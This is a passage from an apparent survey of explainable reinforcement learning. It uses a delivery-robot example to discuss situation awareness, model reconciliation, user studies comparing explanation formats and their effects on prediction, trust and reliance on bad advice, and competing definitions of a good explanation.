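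People in the same role can need different explanations. At the seminar, Claudia Goldman presented an online study in which more than 800 people experienced simulated automated driving. Notifications about the car's behaviour could increase understanding and trust, but the results varied with age, gender and experience of driver assistance. Understanding and trust both rose significantly among people over 60 who had used automated driving features and did not initially distrust the technology.

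### Perceive, comprehend, project

Researchers who study pilots and other operators of complex machines call a person's grasp of what is going on *situation awareness*. It has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, use these levels to work out what an explanation should contain. The table applies them to a day when blockages have risen to 30% and the robot takes the long corridor.

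| Level | The operator should know | The clerk should know |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: what is it doing? | It is in the long corridor, and its battery is half full | It has left with the parcel |
| Comprehension: why? | It puts the blockage rate at 30%, and the long corridor is better above 25% | It expects chairs in the short corridor |
| Projection: what will it do next, or in other circumstances? | It will switch back if its estimate falls below 25% | It will reach the office in 6 steps |

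A person can understand why a system acted (comprehension) without being able to predict what it will do next (projection). The clerk knows the correct reason for the robot's detour, but he cannot tell from it whether the robot will switch back when half the chairs are gone.

To find out what explanation each group needs, designers can list a person's goals, the decisions those goals require and the information each decision needs. Researchers may have to watch people at work first. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* concerns treatment decisions in intensive care. Before introducing any AI information, two researchers joined six medical teams on their morning rounds to study how the teams reasoned.

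The *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique* (SAGAT) tests a person's awareness at each level. The experimenter stops a simulation without warning, blanks the display and asks factual questions. A high score shows that the person has the information, but acquiring it may have taken attention away from the job. Sanneman and Shah therefore also consider the person's workload when deciding what to explain and how often, and whether the person's trust matches what the system can do.

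### Correcting the listener's model

A choice often looks wrong because the observer is mistaken about a fact. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) introduced *model reconciliation* in planning research, which treats an explanation as a correction to the observer's model of the task. In one example, a robot tucks in its hand before driving, and the explanation is the single fact that driving requires a tucked hand. Once the observer knows this, the robot's plan is the best one in the observer's model too.

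Let M_R be the robot's model, M_H the person's idea of that model, and π* a plan that is optimal in M_R. An explanation E is a set of changes that bring M_H closer to M_R. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) defines a *minimal complete explanation* as the one with the fewest changes that still makes the plan optimal for the listener:

minimise |E|, subject to cost(π*, M_H + E) = cost*(M_H + E)

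Here |E| is the number of changes, cost(π*, M) is the plan's cost in model M, and cost* is the lowest cost of any plan in that model.

Suppose an office worker thinks chairs block the short corridor on 40% of runs, but the robot's figure is 20%. The worker would value the short corridor at 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−2) = 2.8.

| Model | Short corridor | Long corridor | Choice that looks right |
|---|---|---|---|
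| The robot's | 4.4 | 4.0 | Short |
| The worker's, before the explanation | 2.8 | 4.0 | Long |
| The worker's, after it | 4.4 | 4.0 | Short |

To the worker, turning into the short corridor looks like a loss of 1.2 because they believe chairs block it on 40% of runs. The explainer only needs to tell them that the correct figure is 20%, since they already have the rewards and corridor lengths right. This changes the worker's model, whereas in RLPE the explainer changes the model in which the agent learns.

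A minimal explanation can leave other mistakes in place. If the worker also thinks that the long corridor takes 7 steps, the worker's model gives that corridor a value of 3.0, and correcting the blockage rate is still enough to justify the robot's choice. But if blockages later rise to 30%, the worker will value the short corridor at 3.6 and the long one at 3.0, and so expect the robot to take the short one, when it correctly takes the long one. A passer-by may never notice, but an operator who has to predict the robot every day would be better off with both corrections.

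*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), an empirical follow-up with the same main title, describes a simpler type of explanation that corrects only the listener's beliefs about the actions in the robot's plan. It shows the listener that the plan can work, but not that it is the best one. If the worker believes the long corridor takes 5 steps, its value appears to be 5.0, and accurate information about the short corridor, whose value is 4.4, will not make it look better.

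The robot could also avoid having to explain itself by doing what people expect. For the worker who believes the 40% figure, it would take the long corridor and lose 0.4 on each run. An explanation takes a moment of the worker's attention only once, so explaining is better if the robot makes the trip often.

Model reconciliation needs a good estimate of what the listener believes, and a robot that has never met the worker doesn't have one. The method also usually assumes that the robot's model is correct. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) notes that an explanation may instead reveal an error in that model. If the worker has counted blockages for a month and arrived at 40%, the robot's figure is probably the one that needs correcting.

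Such a correction, like the sentences generated from a POMDP, is faithful only if the policy uses the model. Baier and colleagues write in the AAAI overview that model reconciliation is relevant to reinforcement learning, but that very little work has applied it there.

### Knowing the task and knowing AI

Researchers may call both the building's caretaker and a visiting machine-learning engineer experts, but the two need different explanations. The caretaker knows which department stacks its chairs in the corridor and on which days, but needs help with the robot's terms, such as "Q-value". The engineer understands those terms and needs facts about the building, because she has never been there before.

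Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, compared people by their knowledge of AI. They recruited 228 people online and analysed the answers of 183, excluding those who finished in under five minutes. Participants saw robots act in four settings, such as walking through rooms to reach a table, and rated eight explanations from 0 (not at all useful) to 10. Each explanation gave either a Q-value ("it has a Q-value of 0.621") or a probability of success ("an 89.7% probability of reaching the table"), chosen at random. Some explanations covered only the chosen action, and others compared it with an alternative.

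| Explanation | 84 non-experts | 22 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value, one action | 1.38 | 7.41 |
| Q-values, two actions | 2.50 | 7.26 |
| Probability, one action | 7.25 | 8.58 |
| Probabilities, two actions | 7.88 | 8.15 |

Experts found all the explanations fairly useful, while non-experts found the Q-values nearly useless. Non-experts also preferred comparisons, whereas experts slightly preferred explanations of a single action. But participants rated their own expertise in machine learning, and their usefulness ratings don't show that the explanations helped anyone predict the robot's behavior better.

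The probabilities themselves deserve some suspicion. In one of the methods that Cruz and colleagues used, the program never counts successes. It calculates the probability from the Q-value and the total reward Rᵀ for finishing the task, and keeps the result between 0 and 1:

P ≈ ½ log₁₀(Q / Rᵀ) + 1

With a total reward of 1, a Q-value of 0.621 converts to 0.897, which matches the two explanations quoted above. The non-experts may therefore have given very different ratings to the same value expressed in two forms. A chance of success can also fail to explain a choice. The delivery robot reaches the office by either corridor, so both would have a 100% chance of success.

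### Saliency, reward bars, both or neither

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested 124 people for *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. However, 97 of the participants had at least ten hours' experience with strategy games, so most knew something about this kind of task.

The agent controlled a tank and had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted its target, then saw what it did. A control group saw nothing else, while the other groups also received saliency maps, reward-decomposition bars, or both. At the end, all participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

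People who received both explanations described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). The two displays also drew attention to different things. All eight people who noticed the agent's paranoia about attacking its own units, mentioned earlier, had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death, ten had seen saliency maps. The scoring of the descriptions may favour the bars somewhat, because participants got credit for saying that the agent maximised its score, and the tutorial had introduced the bars as predictions of that score.

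Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. At four decision points, at least 75% of the control group predicted the target without any help. At three others, the control group did best and the people with both explanations did worst. Some of them tried to weigh every map and bar, when the right guess was the enemy with the lowest health. This group also ran out of time at 17 decisions, compared with 10 for all the other groups combined. No group's predictions improved over the session.

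Anderson and colleagues recommend offering explanations on demand. This would have spared people unnecessary explanations when the agent was easy to predict, but it relies on them to recognise when they need one. At some decision points, every group predicted the agent's action less accurately than the 25% expected from guessing, because the agent did something that seemed counter-intuitive. A person who feels sure of a wrong prediction has little reason to ask for an explanation.

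### Building a house with a robot

Participants in these experiments could give the explanation their full attention. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) had people attend to explanations while building a four-level house of 89 parts in Minecraft with a robot teammate. The robot could gather materials and craft some parts, but only the human could build.

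Two small decision trees, each with four leaves, controlled the robot. One inferred what the human was doing and the other chose the robot's action. The action tree changed over five phases of the task. The researchers wrote the trees by hand and adjusted them after a pilot with 30 people so that the robot would cooperate well.

Study 1 tested what people learned from the explanations. Each of the 48 participants watched three episodes of about ten minutes: one without an explanation, one with a short status phrase giving the trees' current outputs, and one with the full trees and the active branch highlighted. The episodes paused every two minutes for SAGAT questions.

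| Level | Status phrase, compared with no explanation | Decision trees, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Comprehension | Better (p < 0.05) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| Projection | No significant improvement | Better (p < 0.05) |

Participants could always see the game from both players' viewpoints, which was apparently enough for perception. They also answered projection questions, such as what the robot would do if its inputs were different. The trees contain the answers, so the result mainly shows that people can read a tree with four leaves and remember it briefly.

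In study 2, the house was built by 30 people aged 18 to 23 who had all played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. They first built it alone, then once with each type of explanation in random order, believing they had three different teammates. Half saw information from both trees, and half saw information only from the action tree. The study measured how long they took to finish.

The researchers found two clusters in the solo building times and labelled the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Novices finished significantly faster with status phrases than with no explanation or with the trees, and the trees helped them no more than having no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display covered both trees instead of one, which fits the researchers' view that, for experts, the effort of reading the display outweighed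 the benefit.

Yet experts and novices gave similar ratings. Overall, people judged the same robot to be more intelligent and a better teammate when it came with decision trees than when it came without explanations, even though the trees made nobody faster. A designer who relied on a satisfaction survey would have chosen the trees for everyone.

The evidence that explanations hurt experts is thin. It comes from 17 people, and the test result (t = 2.09 with 33 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. The researchers did not plan the split into two groups, so a different split might have given a different result. It helps that they based the split on the solo task rather than on the times they wanted to explain. Even the novices knew the game, and the study did not compare people by their knowledge of AI.

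The hand-written trees limit the conclusions. They were exact and tiny, whereas trees distilled from trained networks can have hundreds of nodes, so explanations of a trained policy would probably be harder to use. But the researchers had tuned the robot to be cooperative, so an experienced player could probably guess most of what it did. Experts might have found explanations worth their attention if the robot had behaved strangely.

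### When the car does something odd

A more recent experiment separates surprising behaviour from ordinary behaviour. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) modified a network that scores possible paths for a car and picks the best one. They replaced its last layer with a classifier for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and added a layer that calculates the scores from these concepts alone. The driver sees the probability of each concept.

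On a private track, the car kept braking beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver thought the cone was the cause. The display showed a high probability for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. When the team removed the cone, the car still braked in the same place. The system had apparently misclassified the scene as one with a stopped vehicle ahead.

Kenny and colleagues then showed recordings of three such events to 9 drivers and engineers from the company that makes the car, and to 30 members of the public. The explanations improved the mental models of 8 of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 others, with no significant difference in how the two groups changed their minds. With only nine experts, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. All three events had also misled a professional driver at first, so expertise was less of an advantage than it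 would be in ordinary traffic.

A larger study used SAGAT with 100 people, who watched recordings from public roads. A control group saw placeholder information about the car's motion, so both groups had something to read. In surprising situations, the explanations improved all three levels of awareness, by 1.29 standard deviations for perception, 1.00 for comprehension and 0.61 for projection. In unsurprising situations, they had no significant effect. This fits the idea that the Minecraft experts gained nothing because their teammate rarely surprised them. However, the participants had nothing to do but watch, so the study did not measure how reading the display would affect someone who was also driving.

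### Doctors and dosing advice

Intensive-care doctors know their task well, but few are trained in reinforcement learning. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested 86 of these doctors with the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system sorts patients into 750 states and suggests a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

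Each doctor prescribed both for a series of patients on a computer. For each patient, the doctor saw either the medical data alone or the data with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given in similar cases, the AI's suggestion, or the AI's suggestion with an explanation. The table gives the average distance between these prescriptions and those of doctors who saw only the data.

| Added information | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
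|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's suggestion significantly influenced the doctors, and adding an explanation did not increase that influence. Years of clinical experience made almost no difference to how closely doctors followed the advice. Doctors who called the explanations useful did not follow the explained advice more closely, which Nagendran and colleagues take as a reason to doubt self-reports as a measure of explanations.

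The explanation was weak for this purpose. It listed the five features that best matched the patient to the typical patient in the assigned state. This helps explain why the system put the patient in that state, but not why the suggested dose is best there or what should happen over the next few hours. Some doctors also said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this kind of feature list than against explanations in general.

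A shift in dose also measures influence rather than benefit, because an explanation could lead doctors to accept more good advice and less bad advice without changing the average shift. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a later experiment with simulated patients, in which doctors changed their prescription in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Some suggestions were unsafe, and doctors whose initial doses were far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept these.

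Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of decisions directly in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They first checked an AI system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 patients. The recommendations were better than the original treatment overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex cases, with one of three types of advice. Physicians who received a plain recommendation chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, although following every recommendation would have been optimal only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who received a less prescriptive type of advice chose the optimal treatment 42.9% of the time.

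These physicians evidently recognised much of the bad advice from their own knowledge of sepsis. However, they could not know from clinical experience that the system does worse in complex cases. A developer can find this out by testing the system on thousands of records, but a list of one patient's most typical features would not show it.

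## What people prefer and what helps them predict the agent

The Minecraft players rated their robot more highly when it came with decision trees, although the trees made nobody faster. These ratings measure *perceived usability*, or how useful, easy or pleasant people find an explanation. *Measured usefulness* is what people can do with the explanation, such as predict the agent's next move or reject bad advice. Some studies measure only perceived usability. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that 128 people felt they understood XAI visualisations better, and trusted them more, when a language model's explanation was added. Both results are self-ratings, so they do not show that anyone understood more.

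### One driving policy in four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, measured both which explanations people preferred and how well the same explanations helped them predict the agent. The agent was a simulated car on a three-lane highway, and its policy was a decision tree of depth three. They presented this policy in four formats: the tree itself, plain text generated from a template, a simplified and better laid-out text, and a program of if-else statements. Because the tree was the car's actual policy, all four formats were faithful and complete and differed only in presentation.

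The 231 participants, recruited online, each saw one format. They first watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed, although the same policy produced both videos. Next they watched four eight-second clips and predicted what the car would do after each, choosing from five answers and stating their confidence. They then made the same four predictions with the explanation in front of them, and finally filled in a survey. The score for each person is:

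score = Σᵢ cₐ,ᵢ δₐ,ᵢ − Σᵢ c_b,ᵢ δ_b,ᵢ

Each sum covers the four questions. The letter a marks answers given after the explanation, and b marks answers given before it. δ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence, from 0.2 ("not confident at all") to 1 ("extremely confident"). The score can range from −8 to 8. An invented participant might answer as follows.

| Question | Before: answer, confidence | Points | After: answer, confidence | Points |
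|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong, 0.6 | −0.6 | Correct, 0.8 | +0.8 |
| 2 | Correct, 0.4 | +0.4 | Correct, 1.0 | +1.0 |
| 3 | Wrong, 0.4 | −0.4 | Wrong, 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 4 | Correct, 0.6 | +0.6 | Correct, 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Total | | 0.0 | | +1.8 |

This participant scores 1.8 − 0.0 = 1.8. Growing confidence in the wrong third answer lowered the score by 0.4 points. The score can also rise without any new correct answers. Someone who gets the same three of the four questions right both times, and moves from "slightly" to "very" confident on all four, gains 0.8. Tambwekar and Gombolay therefore also compared the number of correct answers alone.

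| Measure | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Correct predictions with the explanation | Tree better than either text |
| Confidence-weighted score | Tree and program better than simplified text |
| Perceived usefulness | Simplified text above tree and program |
| Perceived ease of use | Tree and both texts above program |
| Intention to use | Simplified text above program |
| Trust | None |

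People rated the simplified text more useful than the tree, but predicted the car's behavior better with the tree. With the tree, they gave an estimated 1.3 more correct answers out of four and scored about 2.5 points higher on the weighted score. The tree may have helped because a reader can follow a single path through three questions, whereas a reader of the text has to find the sentences that apply. The ratings conflict with this result only on perceived usefulness, a scale of three questions. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly.

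The result also depends on readers' computer science experience, which only 46 participants reported having. For people with little experience, the tree's score advantage over the simplified text was about 2.2 points smaller, and the program's was about 1.4 points smaller. It is unclear from the paper how these estimates combine with the main ones. If they all come from one regression, the tree's advantage for inexperienced readers was only about 0.4 points and the program's was zero, so most of the benefit went to the minority with experience. Experience also made people rate the program more favourably compared with the texts, so both their preference for the program and its benefit to them increased with experience.

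Seeing the car crash worsened people's attitude to the explainable agent, for instance whether they thought using it was a good idea. It had no significant effect on perceived usefulness, ease of use, intention to use or the prediction score, and the result for trust was inconclusive. Similarly, an office worker who has just found the delivery robot stuck behind the chairs may rate its display poorly, even if the display helps them predict the robot as well as before.

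### Leaving out what the listener already knows

An explanation that states only how a policy differs from a familiar one, like the one-line update for the delivery robot, is shorter than a complete explanation. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* tested whether it also makes an agent easier to predict. Participants memorised the policy of a player called Alice, who moves up a maze if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, and stays put if something blocks her. They then used decision trees to predict another player's moves. Every leaf of a complete tree gave an action, while some leaves of a contrastive tree were labelled "same as Alice".

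Small trees had 4 or 5 leaves and large ones had 9 or 10. The 51 people in the analysis saw both kinds of explanation in all four combinations of size.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Faster to use | Rated easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | No significant difference | Complete |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete | Complete |
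| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete | No significant difference |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | No significant difference | No significant difference |

None of the differences in accuracy were significant, but participants had been told to put accuracy before speed, so response time was the main measure. Complete trees did better on response time, perceived difficulty or both whenever they were no larger than the contrastive trees. Contrastive trees never did significantly better, even when they were about half the size. Having to keep Alice's policy in mind may have cancelled out the benefit of a smaller tree.

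The experiment excluded 36 of the 87 participants because they failed the practice questions, so the results apply to people who are fairly comfortable with decision trees. The largest trees had only ten leaves, and contrast may be more useful for a policy with hundreds of rules.

In the pilot study by van der Waa and colleagues, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations, chose the one they thought helped them most, and said which properties had influenced their choice. They were not asked to predict the agent's moves. They preferred explanations that covered the whole policy and those that gave ample information rather than little. The preference for more information fits the maze results, where the fuller description often did better, but it is weak evidence for making explanations longer, since extra displays sometimes made predictions worse in the strategy-game study.

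Contrast works differently when the user asks about one alternative action. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In its example, an agent that wants coffee fetches its own staff card to get into the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you do that?" has six parts, including the absence of a colleague who has a coffee machine. The answer to "why your own card and not a colleague's?" has two parts, that its own card was available and that it prefers to use that one.

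Winikoff then surveyed people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, comparing full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation. The analysis included 104 people. They preferred the contrastive version in two of six scenarios and the full version in two others, and had no significant preference in the other two. In one scenario, the contrastive version explained why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so it did not mention that the pancake was ready to turn. Anyone who had not thought of tossing it would have found this answer odd.

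People trusted both machines more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. In two scenarios, people given full explanations were less sure that the machine had acted correctly than people given none. All of these measures are opinions. Higher trust is an advantage if the machine is trustworthy, but the survey did not test whether people could tell when it was not.

### When ratings and results agree

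In several experiments, the explanations that people rated higher also led to better results. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, people with explanations correctly identified the cause of an agent's problem in 65% of their answers, compared with 27% for people without them. The explanations also raised satisfaction. The experiential explanations of Alabdulkarim and colleagues led to the best predictions and received higher satisfaction ratings than heatmaps (3.71 against 2.63). Outside sequential decisions, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested ways to support people answering questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Explanations written by a language model received the best ratings and led to the highest accuracy, 72.5%, compared with 48.5% when people saw only the AI's answer.

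By contrast, participants in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) were dissatisfied with altered game images, even though the images helped them understand the agents. People's ratings may reflect how much an explanation helps them when it states what they need in plain words, but people may underrate it when they have to work that out from a diagram or picture. These experiments did not test this directly.

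People may also like an explanation that is wrong. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), some participants admitted in interviews that certain explanations did not match the agent's strategy, yet still liked them at least as much as the alternative. They argued that the explanations could be valid for another policy.

People can also predict an algorithm's behavior well with a poor mental model of it. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski et al. (2026) asked 1,250 people to predict what algorithms would do. Of these participants, 8% reached at least 80% accuracy with a model that matched the algorithm poorly or not at all. Those whose model fully matched were right 97.5% of the time, but only 133 people had a model that matched fully or closely. Most people's difficulty was forming the right model, since those who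 had one could usually apply it.

### Choosing a format for each person

If the best format varies from person to person, a system could adapt its explanations to each user. *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023) reported early results from 17 people, which suggested that asking users what they want would not be enough. For several participants, the format they liked best also led them to accept bad advice most often.

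*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) reports the larger experiments. Participants directed a simulated car through a city with hidden roadblocks. At every junction, an assistant suggested a turn and justified it with a sentence, a map of important features or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and participants could identify these because the explanation included an irrelevant reason, such as the weather.

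In the first experiment, 30 people used all three formats. They liked sentences best, and accepted bad advice less often with sentences than with feature maps. Decision trees were the slowest to read and the least popular, but led to the fewest consecutive mistakes. Sentences may suit this task because an irrelevant word stands out in them. The tree may have done better in the highway study because predicting what a car will do requires applying a whole set of rules.

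For the second experiment, Silva and colleagues built a system that chooses a format at each junction. For every format, it counts all uses n, bad experiences n₋ and good experiences n₊, and calculates:

v = −(n₋ × n / n₊) / k

Here k is the number of formats with at least one bad experience. A standard function, softmax, turns the three values of v into probabilities that add up to 1. If a bad experience means that the user did not want to see the format again, the result is a preference distribution d_P. If it means a wrong turn, the result is a performance distribution d_T. The system mixes the two:

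d_B = λ d_P + (1 − λ) d_T

A neural network predicts the user's next turn. If it predicts the right turn, λ is the probability it gives to that turn, so the system mostly follows the user's preferences. If it predicts a wrong turn, λ is 1 minus the probability of that turn, and performance usually counts for more. The table shows an invented user who has seen each format ten times.

| Format | Unwanted | Wrong turns | d_P | d_T | d_B if the right turn has probability 0.9 | d_B if a wrong turn has probability 0.8 |
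|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Feature map | 1 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Decision tree | 5 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

This user likes feature maps but makes the most mistakes with them. The system will probably show a map when a mistake is unlikely and a sentence when the user seems about to make one.

Each of the 60 participants tried the balanced system and one of four alternatives. People accepted less bad advice (p = 0.02) and took fewer unnecessary steps (p = 0.04) with the balanced system than with one that followed preferences alone. The preference-only system received more positive feedback during the drive, but afterwards people seemed to feel that the balanced system had suited their preferences better. The balanced system also did better on preference than random formats, and people accepted less bad advice with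 it.

The balanced system did not differ significantly from one that considered only performance, or from one that gave everyone sentences. With about 15 people per comparison, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to adapt to preferences alone, though it offers little support for choosing the balanced system over a single good format. The system also had to know the best turn at every junction, and outside an experiment an assistant could use that knowledge to avoid giving wrong advice.

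### Other ways to personalise

Some systems adapt the content of an explanation to the listener. Saulières describes a 2024 method by Soni that sorts users into types and treats a new user's type as the hidden state of a POMDP, which the explainer has to infer much as the delivery robot infers a blockage. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) gives a robot a memory of what each user already knows so that it can shorten its explanations. The tests measured whether the robot retrieved the correct information and how much shorter its explanations became, but not how the explanations affected users.

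Trials of adapting explanations to users' expertise give mixed results. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) used a language model to rewrite explanations of task plans for readers with different expertise. Understanding tended to improve, but evaluators correctly identified the intended type of reader only 49.8% of the time for a construction task and 62.4% for an agricultural one. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), people answered certification exam questions with an AI assistant. Adapting its answers to their expertise moderately improved their results and their ratings of the answers. But detailed examples helped non-experts less under time pressure, although people preferred such detail when they weren't in a hurry.

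Explanations could also be tailored to personality. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) found that students with little inclination towards demanding thought (a low *need for cognition*) paid less attention to explanations of a tutoring program's hints. The explanations improved learning only for less conscientious students. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) questions the whole approach, arguing that researchers may favour such traits partly because they are easy to collect and apply. It warns that personalisation could take up a lot of effort for little benefit.

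### Should a system follow likes or results?

The main argument for following preferences is that an explanation cannot help someone who ignores it. One participant in the highway study skipped the text explanation and relied on the video, describing themselves as "better with visual learning". *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) reports the same problem in students with low need for cognition and low conscientiousness. When the tutoring program hid its explanations behind a button, 9 of 16 students never opened them. Four saw no need for an explanation, three had not noticed the button and two did not want to be distracted.

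For another 20 students, Bahel and colleagues had the program display the first page alongside each hint and ask for confirmation if they closed it within 27 seconds. They did not make the explanations more appealing. Fourteen students went on to further pages. These students achieved on average 70% of the possible improvement between the first and second tests, compared with 20% in the other group. They also tended to find the explanations more confusing and distracting, although these differences were not significant. The trial included no students with other traits, so it supports showing explanations upfront to students like these but does not show that tailoring is better than showing them to everyone.

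The argument for following results rather than preferences is that explanations people like can lead them to accept bad advice, as happened with the preference-only driving assistant. The same risk arises when developers train a language model to write explanations that people prefer. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that users favour fluent and agreeable text and that training for preference can weaken human oversight. It therefore uses people's decisions as the training target.

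Where mistakes have serious consequences, the present evidence favors choosing the explanation format that gives the best results, and using people's preferences to decide between formats that work about equally well. Participants in the driving study did not seem to mind formats they didn't want as long as they were making progress. But they were paid to finish a session of about an hour, whereas an office worker can stop reading the delivery robot's display on the first day. A system that chooses formats by results also needs a way to observe those results. For example, the robot could occasionally ask its operator to predict which corridor it will take next, then compare the prediction with the corridor it takes.

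## Competing definitions and written standards of a good explanation

One way to test a robot's explanation is to ask its operator to predict the robot's next turn. By this definition, the explanation is good if the prediction is correct. Under other definitions, correct predictions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation.

Two extreme explanations of the delivery robot show where the definitions differ. Suppose a decision tree with a thousand leaves controls the robot. The first explanation is a printout of the tree, which is exact and complete but far too long to read. The second is a sentence on the robot's display: "I'm taking the long corridor because chairs are blocking the short one." Anyone can understand it, but it is partly wrong because the robot has only heard a scraping noise, which raises its estimated chance of a blockage from 20% to 43%. The short corridor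 is clear on 57% of the runs when the robot hears the noise.

### Causes, conversations and reasons on request

Merhout and Inclezan quote Josephson and Josephson's definition of an explanation as "an assignment of causal responsibility". The printout contains the conditions behind every decision but doesn't identify the ones behind this turn. Someone would have to follow one path through the tree to find them. The display identifies the wrong cause, because the robot turned in response to the noise and would have turned even if the corridor had been clear.

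Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveys more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other. It concludes that explanations are contrastive (people ask why one thing happened rather than another), selected (people pick out one or two causes and rarely expect a complete list) and social (the explainer adapts them to what the listener seems to believe). By this account, the printout is hardly an explanation. The sentence has the right form, but truth matters in Miller's account too. Merhout and Inclezan also adopt the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, which include giving only answers that are true to the best of one's knowledge. Under that rule, a robot that estimates a 43% chance of a blockage has no grounds for saying there is one.

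Miller's fourth conclusion is that causes explain better than probabilities. "The short corridor is clear on 80% of runs" is a statistical generalisation, and he expects people to find it unsatisfying unless they also learn its cause, such as a department stacking its chairs there after meetings. Non-experts in the study by Cruz and colleagues rated probabilities highly, but the study compared probabilities with Q-values rather than causes.

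A contrastive explanation compares what happened with an alternative, but people often don't say which one they mean. Baier and colleagues report a discussion in which a seminar group gave the example "Why did you open the door?", which could mean "instead of leaving it closed" or "instead of opening the window". The group suggested assuming the smallest departure from what happened, or preparing a list of common alternatives from user studies. Either method can select the wrong alternative. For example, someone who asks why the robot took the long corridor may have expected it to wait at the loading bay. Miller also focuses on everyday explanations of particular events, so his account gives less guidance on explaining a whole policy.

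Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose *interpretability* as the field's single term. They define it as the ability to generate explanations of a model's decisions and present them so that non-experts can understand them and, ultimately, predict what the model will do. They do not list accuracy as a condition, but the prediction requirement partly covers it.

The robot avoids the short corridor exactly when it hears the noise. Suppose an office worker who can see the corridor believes the sentence on the display and expects the robot to avoid the corridor exactly when chairs block it. The worker will be right when there is both a blockage and a noise (12% of runs) and when there is neither (64%), or 76% of the time. Always guessing "short" would be right 72% of the time, so the sentence barely helps. But an explanation that names the wrong cause could easily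 pass this test if that cause nearly always coincided with the real one.

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, define an ability of the agent rather than a property of an explanation. At the 2024 seminar, Langley described this *explainable agency* as the ability to provide, on request, the reasons for the choices that led to the agent's activities. The 2017 paper breaks it down into four abilities:

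- explaining decisions made while planning, including the alternatives the agent considered
- reporting what it did, in as much or as little detail as the listener wants
- explaining how events departed from the plan and how it adapted
- expressing all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people recognise

Langley and colleagues wrote this definition for agents that act over long periods, such as a military robot that carries out a mission and answers questions afterwards. Such an agent has to record its options and reasons as it goes, because it can't reliably reconstruct them later. A program could use a tree to find answers, but a printout of the tree doesn't answer a question by itself. The sentence about chairs does, so it has at least the form of a reason given on request. Langley and colleagues admit that an agent with all four abilities may still explain itself badly.

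### Explainability as a property of all possible runs

In *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) ask whether a system gives people enough information to work out why something happened, rather than what makes an individual explanation good. This requirement is a *hyperproperty*, a property that one can check only by comparing several possible runs of a system. A single run is not enough because what a person knows depends on what else could have happened given the same observations.

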